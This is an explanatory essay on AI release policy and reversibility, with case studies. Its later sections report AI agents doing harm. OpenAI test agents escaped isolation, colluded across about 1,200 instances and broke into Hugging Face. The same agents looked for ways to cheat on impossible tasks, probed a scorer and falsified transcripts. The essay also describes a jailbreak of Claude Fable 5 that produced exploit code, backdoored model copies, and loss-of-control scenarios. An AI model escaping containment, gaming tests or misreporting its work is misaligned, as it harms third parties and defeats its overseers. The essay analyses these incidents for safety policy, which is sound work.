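For comparison, two tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other. The first four benchmarks in the table therefore measured much the same thing as ordinary capability tests, and a company could have announced progress on them after just training a larger model. Ren and colleagues give a real example from BBQ, a bias benchmark that includes unambiguous questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones that test for bias. Scores on the unambiguous questions had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure.

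A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. A model that recognises moral considerations more reliably may really be safer for some purposes, and a measure that mostly tracks capability across many models can still help compare two versions of one model. The figures are also dated, because the study covered models such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral. Its more lasting finding may be that the researchers could not predict from plausible arguments which benchmarks were distinct from capability. A regulator would therefore need to see a benchmark's correlation with capability before accepting a safety score as evidence.

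### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

Safety research can also make AI more capable, which Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call a capabilities externality in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Training a model to satisfy its users will probably make it more intelligent, because users prefer intelligent models. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more honest, but it can also mean making it more accurate, which is an ordinary goal of AI research.

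Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that greater capability has mixed effects on safety. They don't regard it as bad in itself, since a more intelligent system may avoid some mistakes. But they say researchers who want to reduce risk should measure a method's effect on both safety and general ability, and prefer methods that improve the balance between the two. They show that this is possible in image recognition, where more accurate models generally detect anomalies better, but some methods improve anomaly detection without much effect on accuracy.

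Guest and colleagues describe several ways in which safety work could bring more capable systems closer:

- Human feedback made GPT-4 more useful, which may have brought OpenAI more money for training its successors. Success also attracts rivals, and Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" after the launch of ChatGPT.
- Researchers may stumble on something useful. One group that extended how much text a model can handle said that it relied on inspiration from interpretability research.
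- People who want to build more capable AI can present their work as safety research and spend money intended for safety.
- Warnings about powerful AI may persuade people to build it. Concern about large-scale risks played some part in the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

They expect accidental discoveries to matter little because so many people are already trying to advance capabilities deliberately. This argument is weaker for usefulness, because developers are rewarded for it immediately and can reinvest the proceeds.

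A richer developer can also spend more on safety, so extra revenue need not increase the risk. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes this argument for a developer that is in a hurry but reasonable: capability research increases its safety budget. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give a formula that shows what the result depends on. If a developer uses an amount *X_p* of computing power for performance and *X_s* for safety, then

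performance: *p* = *B* × *X_p*^β

safety: *s* = *A* × *X_s*^α × *p*^(−θ)

Here *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, and *A* and *B* are constants. α describes how quickly extra computing power improves safety, β describes how quickly it improves performance, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Multiplying both amounts of computing power by *c* multiplies *s* by *c*^(α − θβ).

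Suppose that α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 2, doubling all the computing power, including the part used for safety, reduces the odds of avoiding disaster by about 29 per cent. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling improves the odds by about 19 per cent. The direction of the effect depends on whether θ is larger than α/β, and Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does.

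Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards. But they warn that this secrecy would make the findings harder to check and build on, and they think it will often be the wrong choice.

### Making developers bear the cost

If the valley exists because developers don't pay for most of the harm they cause, the law could make them pay. In the invented example, a developer liable for the full 1,000 would release the system only if the probability of an accident were below 1 per cent, as society would want. But a company can't pay more than it has. If this one could pay only 200, it would release the system at any probability below 5 per cent. After a catastrophe, most damages claims would go unpaid. Liability can therefore shrink the valley a great deal for ordinary accidents, but it works worst for catastrophic ones.

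Under a licensing system, a regulator can refuse a release that is too risky for society before any harm happens. Guest and colleagues favour licensing and also mention commitments by developers to share very large profits. If such a commitment took half the benefit in the example, the developer's threshold would fall from 20 to 10 per cent.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which weak rules can make matters worse, while suitable safety standards for both the makers of general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it can leave all of them better off. The standards bind everyone at once, so a company can be careful without worrying that the others will neglect safety.

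Reducing the number of competitors might also help. In a model of the race for AGI by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn (UChicago Harris, 2026), splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because that developer no longer has to fear its rivals. But a small subsidy can increase the risk, and a large one would give a single company extraordinary power.

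### When the unsafe system is coming anyway

The dangerous valley arises only if the developer would otherwise have waited. If it would have released the system anyway, with the probability at 30 per cent, society's expected loss would have been 290, and research that cuts the probability to 10 per cent reduces that loss by 200.

In the example, the research reduces harm by 200 if the developer would have released the system anyway and increases it by 90 if not. Nobody knows in advance which case applies, but on average the research reduces harm if the chance of release without it is above about 31 per cent.

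Competition can increase that chance. Stafford and colleagues recall that physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The calculations behind the fear were wrong, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. The project went ahead anyway, partly because the United States feared a German bomb. But a system that fails often and visibly is hard to sell, and Guest and colleagues note that developers may hold back badly aligned systems simply because they aren't useful. The assumption that an unsafe system would have been released anyway is more plausible when the danger is rare or hidden, since customers will still want the product.

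Safety research also includes testing, which can prevent a release. Suppose the developer in the example plans to release the system because it believes the probability of an accident is 5 per cent, when it is really 30. An accurate test would stop the release and save society an expected loss of 290. But if the true probability is 10 per cent, the test makes no difference, because the developer is willing to release the system at that level of risk. Testing can therefore correct a developer's false sense of security and still leave society in the valley, unless a regulator or a court has lowered the risk the developer will accept.

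The people who run the tests may also want the product to pass. Guest and colleagues recommend outside auditors for high-risk systems, because auditors have less to gain from a favourable result. Guest and colleagues also want developers to remain able to change or withdraw a system after release, in case the tests prove wrong.

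## What makes a release irreversible?

A developer that wants to take back a dangerous system can try to end people's access to the model, get rid of the copies, stop others from knowing how to build it, or undo the harm the model has already done. People often use "irreversible" for all four, but a developer can succeed at one and fail at the rest.

Suppose a company switches off a hosted model because fraudsters have been using it. This ends their access but doesn't recover the money they have already stolen. The company still has a copy, which it would need to restore the model. Its engineers, and anyone who has read their papers, still know how to make another.

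The knowledge needed to rebuild a model can also spread separately from copies of it. *Beyond the Binary* points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so people can download and alter the model but not rebuild it. In 2019, by contrast, several groups reproduced GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version.

Whether anyone can undo the harm depends mostly on the kind of harm. A bank can refund stolen money and a software company can fix a flaw that an attacker has exploited, but nobody can reverse a death. Withdrawing a model can at best prevent further harm.

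### From internal use to a published idea

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks releases on six levels, from systems that nobody outside the developer can access to systems that anyone can download in full. Systems further along the scale are easier for outsiders to study, but their risks are harder for the developer to control. The table follows a similar order but lists customer retraining and published ideas separately.

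| Form of release | What the developer can still see | What it can still change | What it can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Everything its staff do with the model | The model and everything around it | All use, and it can delete every copy |
| Access for selected partners | All use if it hosts the model, little if partners hold copies | The model, if it hosts it | A partner's account, but not a copy the partner has passed on |
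| Public hosted service | Requests and answers, for as long as it keeps records | The model and its filters, for all users at once | Access for one customer or for everyone |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The same, plus the examples customers train on | The same, plus the limits on retraining | The same, plus each customer's own version |
| Downloadable weights | Download counts and whatever users make public | Future versions only | Downloads from its own page |
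| Published code and data | Whatever users make public | Future versions only | Downloads from its own page |
| Published idea | Whatever others publish about it | Nothing, though it can publish a correction | Nothing |

Developers can give partners a copy of a model or let them use it through an interface. When OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with four research organisations, it gave some the model under a legal agreement, let some use it through a secure interface, or did both. OpenAI could have ended a partner's access to the interface by closing an account, but it would have had to rely on a partner with a copy to keep its word. Solaiman considers restrictions on who may download a model an unreliable technical barrier, because researchers share things with colleagues and the developer cannot see them do it. She still thinks the restrictions are worth having because they make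 access somewhat harder.

A public hosted service reaches far more people than a copy given to one trusted partner, but the developer keeps more control over the service. The developer can monitor it for risky behaviour, limit how many requests each customer makes, and change the model quickly.

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers train their own version of a model on examples they supply, while the weights stay with the provider. The provider's safety tests of the original model don't cover these new versions. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. A provider can test each new version and delete the unsafe ones, which nobody can do for versions that people make on their own computers.

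The largest loss of control comes when the public can download the weights. Before that point, a developer can update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor use and shut the system down, according to Zhang (2026) in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Afterwards it can do none of these. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it only helps against people the developer can identify and take to court. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but according to *Beyond the Binary* this did not prevent the alleged use of its models for Chinese military purposes.

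The table ranks releases by how hard they are to reverse, not by how dangerous they are. Published ideas come last because nobody can make readers forget them, but a model's weights are usually much more immediately useful to a wrongdoer than a paper.

### Why copies persist

Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, but copying it takes no more than copying any other large file. Size limits who can run a model, since the biggest ones need more than a home computer, but it is much less of a barrier to storing a model and passing it on.

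On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone on the anonymous forum 4chan posted a link to the entire package on BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. Other users soon put the models on ordinary hosting sites as well. Meta sent takedown requests, and Vice reported that one copy on GitHub, a site for sharing code, had gone offline after Meta complained of copyright infringement. Such requests can work against a company with a legal department, but they do little to stop strangers from passing a file directly to each other.

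That June, in a US Senate (2023) letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote that Meta should have expected the model to spread. They asked whether it had considered giving researchers access through a hosted service instead. The senators could point to little actual harm. Their examples of LLaMA's use were some automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and a chatbot that gave wrong and troubling answers, and they acknowledged that the full scope of abuse "remains to be seen". The leak is therefore good evidence about how much control a developer keeps over a model it shares, but weak evidence about how dangerous the model's spread is.

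Meta never intended to make LLaMA public, but Microsoft has twice published a model deliberately and then withdrawn it. In April 2024 its researchers released WizardLM 2, a language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded the model before it was deleted and put it back online.

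The other model was VibeVoice, which turns text into realistic speech. Microsoft published it on 25 August 2025. On 5 September, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". But a user had saved the largest version the day before, according to *vibevoice-models*, a page offering copies. Microsoft had also released the model under a licence that allows anyone to redistribute it, so it could not make the copyright complaint that Meta had made against LLaMA's distributors.

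According to the same page, the copies still add an inaudible watermark and a spoken notice that AI generated the audio. A safeguard inside a model can therefore keep working after the publisher withdraws the model. But if someone finds a way to defeat the safeguard, Microsoft can't make anyone install a repair, and the people it is meant to restrain are the least likely to install one.

Platforms have similar trouble withdrawing models. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned models that imitate the appearance of real people, which users had used to make pornography without those people's consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the banned models on another large platform. The ban did not end the supply, though it may have reduced it, as the report does not give the number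 of models that disappeared for good.

An old copy of a model can also become more capable than it was at release. Its performance depends partly on any further training and on its harness, the software that supplies tools, breaks up the work and checks the results. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* compared open-weight models with Anthropic's Opus at finding flaws in software. The open-weight models did worse on the harder programs, but a good harness closed most of the gap. One of them, GLM-5.1, matched Opus throughout. It has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5, but its later training was different.

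This is one security researcher's blog post about one kind of task. GLM-5.1's extra training also came from the company that makes the model, so the result doesn't show that outsiders could have done as well. Still, it is enough to undermine any claim that tests before release set a ceiling on what a model will ever do. They measure what it can do with the tools of the time. If a better harness turns a hosted model into a hazard, its developer can test it again and tighten the safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can only warn people. (Defences improve as well, so an old model may also become less dangerous with age.)

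### Using a published idea

The GPT-2 case concerns ideas more than copies. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 and described how it worked, but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the other three in May, August and November, from smallest to largest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the delay was meant to give OpenAI time to study the smaller versions and the public time to adapt.

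OpenAI could not take back any version once it was out, but releasing them in stages let it decide about the next one later. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the version it had just released, could still change its plans for the largest version.

By then, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. A student in Munich planned to publish his version but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could copy the results whether or not OpenAI released the model.

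When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but admitted that it could not know of every threat. The last step in the release also seems to have been small. People rated the credibility of the largest version's writing at 6.91 out of 10, and that of the next largest at 6.72. The GPT-2 case therefore can't show whether a staged release prevents harm, since there may have been little to prevent, but it does show how soon a public description can lead to copies the original developer can't control.

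Still, people who had read about GPT-2 needed computing power, a large collection of text and the skill to train a model before they could reproduce it. Companies and governments can control such things even after an idea is public. A cloud provider can close an account, a government can restrict chip sales, and a laboratory can withhold sensitive data. There is much less to control once someone has downloaded a model's weights, because the model is already trained and running it takes far less computing power than training it.

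This protection weakens as computing becomes cheaper and more people learn the methods. By August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the largest version of GPT-2. Today's most advanced models cost far more to reproduce, so fewer people can use a description of how to build one.

Some ideas take hardly any resources to use because they are ways of altering a model that already exists. For example, people used interpretability research to remove refusals from models whose weights others had released, so they didn't have to train a model from scratch. The risk of publishing such a finding therefore depends on which weights are public, or will be later. A researcher might publish it when no dangerous open-weight model exists, and a company might release such a model a year later,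 after which neither could undo the combination.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for general use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) notes that customers could use it the same day through Anthropic and the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. It was available only as a hosted model, and no customer received the weights.

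Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available only to selected partners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that an official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

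Anthropic received the US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), who was running a script that greeted the model every minute, got his last reply shortly before 9:59 that evening. He lost access about four and a half hours after the order arrived, and other users may have lost it earlier or later. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

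The order was a response to a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which shows that a host can return access selectively.

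Anthropic withdrew a widely available model within an evening and then gave all its users an altered version. Microsoft could do neither with WizardLM 2, even though it acted within hours of the release.

However, the suspension may have prevented very little harm. Anthropic tested other models, including some much weaker ones of its own, and reports that all of them could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anyone who wanted the demonstration could have used those models during the suspension. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, and the government's decision to lift the controls doesn't confirm it, because the classifier was in place by then.

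Anthropic also did not choose to withdraw the model. It complied with the government's order but argued that the flaw was too narrow to justify a recall and that the government had not followed a transparent process. In practice, anyone who can give orders to a model's host can have the model withdrawn, whether or not their reasons are good.

### What a host cannot take back

Even a hosted release cannot be fully reversed, because customers keep the answers they have received and can use them to train other models. In 2023, Stanford researchers openly made a chatbot, Alpaca, by training a LLaMA model on answers from one of OpenAI's hosted models. Stanford soon took Alpaca offline because it gave wrong and troubling answers, but OpenAI could not have disabled it by switching off its own model. A hosted service can also reveal facts its developer has kept private. Solaiman mentions that outsiders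 used access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to work out the sizes of GPT-3's different versions.

This objection is right, but hosted and downloadable models still aren't equivalent. A model trained on another's answers may gain only part of the other's ability, and collecting enough answers takes many requests, which the host can limit or notice. With Fable 5, Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards, although it said the policy had real drawbacks with customers.

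Theft is more serious, because a thief who has the weights has everything a downloader would have, and a leak has the same result. A hosted release is therefore reversible only while the host keeps the weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but Solaiman reports that they leaked after 12 days. Stability AI lost only its control over the timing, because it was going to publish the weights anyway. A developer that meant to keep its weights private would have lost the power to withdraw the model.

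Dependence makes a developer less willing to withdraw a model, even when it still can. If hospitals or banks have built their systems around a model, switching it off can itself cause harm. In this respect, Fable 5 was easy to withdraw because it had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept running. After two years in use, withdrawing it would have been much harder, and the developer might have tolerated a flaw that it would have acted on in the first week.

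Withdrawing a model also achieves less as time passes. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. Once an equally capable model is available for download, switching off the hosted one mainly inconveniences honest customers. A developer that hosts its model therefore has only a limited time in which to withdraw a dangerous capability effectively, and it does not know in advance how long.

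A downloadable release can also be reversed, but only for a much shorter time. If a company deletes a model before anyone has downloaded it, it has taken back everything except what it published about the model. WizardLM 2 was deleted within a few hours, but people had already downloaded it.

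## Why are accidents harder to contain once copies are out?

Accidents with downloaded models are easier to contain than misuse in one respect, because the people running the copies usually want the model corrected, unlike those who misuse it. If a hospital finds that its AI system has been altering patients' records, it will switch the system off and gladly install a repaired version. But users can't act on a fault they haven't heard about, and the developer may not know who they are.

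To contain an accident, someone has to notice that a system is misbehaving, trace the cause, stop the system, and get a correction to every user.

| Step | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The host can monitor all use and compare reports from many customers | Each operator sees only its own copy, and the developer sees none of them |
| Trace | The host has the model, the records of its use and its training history | Operators have the records of use and the developer has the training history, but anyone can experiment on the weights |
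| Stop | The host can stop every copy it runs | Each operator can stop its own copy |
| Correct | One change reaches every user | Each operator has to hear of the correction and install it |

The second column lists what a host can do. In July 2026 OpenAI had all these powers and was slow to use them.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI ran several of its models as agents in an isolated environment, with fewer safeguards than its products have, to test how well they could attack computer systems. The agents got out and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sold to customers, played a smaller part.

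Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to a timeline by Dubach, and disclosed the attack three days later. By then it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was responsible but, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), did not know which model the agent ran on.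 On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data.

Two days later, OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity in its research systems. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

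It had missed several earlier chances. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June an alert led responders to the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, so one company held most of the evidence it needed without putting it together. (This is OpenAI's account of its own conduct, which METR did not set out to check.)

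Even a company that holds every copy of a model can take more than a week to find them all. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it found one more version of the family and shut that down too.

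OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it had stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, and it then decided case by case what could restart. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

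Later that month another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch also failed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. By then OpenAI had tightened its restrictions on internet access, used its own agents to test the new defences, and fixed flaws they found.

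### Tracing the cause

After the agents were stopped, OpenAI searched the records of millions of training and test runs to find out why they had attacked anyone. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their assigned task, and that they did so more often as training went on. The test itself was another cause, because many agents were looking for ways to cheat on problems they could not solve. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

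METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. This was so much text that the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The agents that produced the transcripts had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of those METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

Even with this access, the two investigations differ on the motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says a main driver was agents' attempts to look up solutions online. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The motive could affect the fix, because training agents not to look up answers might not stop them from tampering with a scorer.

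METR recommends that a full investigation also establish whether the developer's fixes address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects this could take weeks or months.

### If many parties had run the same model

Suppose OpenAI had published the research model's weights, and hundreds of companies were running the model when one company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face could still have noticed the attack and cut off access, because a victim's defences don't depend on who holds the weights. The company running the agents could still have stopped them, once someone had worked out which company it was.

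The other steps would have been much harder. One company might have seen the strange messages in May and another the alert in June, with no reason to tell each other. The developer would have had the training history but not the transcripts, unless the companies shared them. If it had found the cause, it could only have asked the other companies to stop using the model.

They would also have used it without the safeguards OpenAI puts around its products. In a test OpenAI designed after the incident, the instructions and software around ChatGPT cut models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. These safeguards are separate from the weights, so someone who downloads a model has to supply their own.

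Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. If staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a serious alert, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The test was favourable because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done, but some monitoring would clearly have been better than none. A small company may not be able to afford such a system or have staff available at all hours to answer its alerts.

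A correction in a later model would also reach fewer people if the earlier model's weights were public. OpenAI built a test to elicit attacks on the surrounding systems when a model can't solve a task. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of runs, while its successor, Astra, never did. OpenAI can retire Sol when it chooses, but if Sol were an open-weight model, people who were happy with it could keep running it for years.

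On the other hand, dispersed operators might never have produced an accident this large. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. Few other organisations could afford that. If many small operators ran the same model, there might be more accidents, but most would probably involve far fewer agents.

### Old faults and altered copies

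Most defects are more ordinary than this. A model might invent legal citations, or leak confidential text when someone words a question in a certain way. Such a fault stays in every downloaded copy until its owner replaces it.

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports their warning that new weights may arrive well after a new threat appears. They therefore recommend that users surround the model with controls they can change quickly, such as filters on requests and answers, limits on access, and human oversight. Providers of hosted models often supply many of these controls. Microsoft and NVIDIA also advise users to act promptly on news of a flaw, because attackers may read the same news. A public warning about an open-weight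 model therefore also shows attackers what to try on users who haven't protected themselves.

Some copies have faults that the original never had. Anyone can alter a model and pass it on, and compressing it or training it further can weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance, so a user who tests only performance would not notice. People also plant faults on purpose. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery altered a copy of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so that it leaked a software project's credentials when it encountered a hidden trigger.

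Testing is unlikely to find such a trigger unless the tester happens to use it. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend first checking a cryptographic signature, which shows whether the file is identical to the one the developer published. This detects tampering after publication but not a fault already in the published model, and some developers don't sign their models.

A competent organisation can manage these problems. Microsoft and NVIDIA say that a system's risk depends on what people use it for and what safeguards they add, as well as on its openness. A bank that runs a signed model behind good filters may be safer than a careless customer of a hosted one. But when anyone can download a model, its safety depends on the care of every organisation that runs it.

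### Losing control of a model with many copies

An ordinary defect does harm roughly in proportion to the number of copies that still have it. Suppose 1,000 organisations run a faulty model, and each has a 99 per cent chance of installing the correction in time. On average, ten faulty copies remain, and the correction prevents 99 per cent of the harm. But if a single faulty copy is enough to cause a catastrophe, all 1,000 organisations need to install the correction in time. If they act independently, the chance of that is only about 1 in 23,000 (0.99 to the power of 1,000).

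Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it, is a special concern for open-weight models because no single party can stop every copy. Researchers might discover a year after a model's release that newer tools make it dangerous to run unattended for weeks. If the model ran only on a host's servers, the host could end all unattended use the same day.

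For this scenario to happen, the model would have to carry out long plans without help, persistently pursue an unwanted goal, and prevent or survive attempts to shut it down. It would also need computers to run on, so either an operator would have to leave it running or it would have to obtain machines and copy itself onto them.

The July incident is evidence for some of these abilities, because the agents worked together for days and took control of other organisations' machines. But they were trying to pass a test and depended on OpenAI's computers. METR describes the attack as winding down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. A model that had escaped human control would have to keep going after its operator ended the run, and the attack on Hugging Face doesn't show that any current model could.

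One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot" and predicted that open-source models would soon have comparable capabilities. Yet in its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of circumstances, including impossible tasks and agents that led one another astray.

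Loss of control over an open-weight model therefore remains speculative, though less so than before July. To run thousands of copies of itself, a model would need data centres, whose owners could cut it off. Developers with more capable and better-controlled models could also use them for defence. How well that defence would work depends on how far ahead those developers are and whether they tell others about the dangers they find.

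### Outside inspection and shared faults

Openness also makes faults easier to notice and trace. METR could examine OpenAI's research model only because OpenAI invited it in, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what METR published. Anyone can experiment on an open-weight model without permission. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, credits such models with greater transparency and widespread testing for dangerous behaviour. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate the attack.

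More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a July letter that open models let people find and repair flaws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports both views, along with a case where finding a flaw did not lead to a repair. The security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and told Moonshot, but had received no reply. The companies' argument is more convincing for finding flaws than for repairing them, because a repair still has to reach every copy.

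Relying on one dominant hosted model also carries risks. If the model has a fault, all its users are exposed at once, and a bad update can reach them as quickly as a good one. A popular open-weight model can also spread a fault widely, but its users don't all have to accept the same update on the same day. They can also keep using the model if the developer withdraws it, which users of Claude Fable 5 could not do when it was suspended in June.

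The model that did most of the damage in July had not been released, and only a small number of OpenAI's staff had used it. Central control did not prevent the attack, and the victim was the first to cut the agents off, but OpenAI could search its records afterwards. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If the agents had belonged to hundreds of separate operators, nobody would have had the records needed to identify all those organisations.

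## When does losing the ability to withdraw a release change the decision?

The ability to withdraw a release is worth having only if the developer might later learn a reason to use it. A developer that knew everything people would do with a model over the next ten years could decide now whether to release it. Real developers have to decide before they know. How much they lose by making a release irreversible therefore depends on what they are likely to learn, and on how much harm they could still prevent by withdrawing the model once they learn it.

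### The value of waiting

Economists first studied this problem in decisions about land. An owner who leaves a valley wild this year can still build on it next year, but once it is built on, the wild valley can't be recovered. Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed such choices in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. The OECD credits them with the idea of quasi-option value, which is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It is a form of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

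Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings society a benefit of 1 in each period people use it. It may also turn out to do harm of 3 per period, for a net loss of 2. There are two periods, and benefits and harms in the second count for 0.9 as much as in the first (the discount factor). The developer can release the model to everyone now or hold it back for one period. By the second period, everyone will know whether it is harmful.

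If the chance that the model is harmful is 25 per cent, a period's use is worth 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25 on average. An irreversible release now brings 0.25 in the first period and 0.225 in the second, or 0.475 in total. A developer that waits will release the model only if it proves harmless, which has a 75 per cent chance, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 and is the better choice. A developer that ignored what it would learn by waiting would value waiting at only 0.225, the average for the second period, and would mistakenly release the model now.

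The quasi-option value is the difference between the two valuations of waiting, which is 0.45. It equals the discounted value of avoiding a 25 per cent chance of losing 2.

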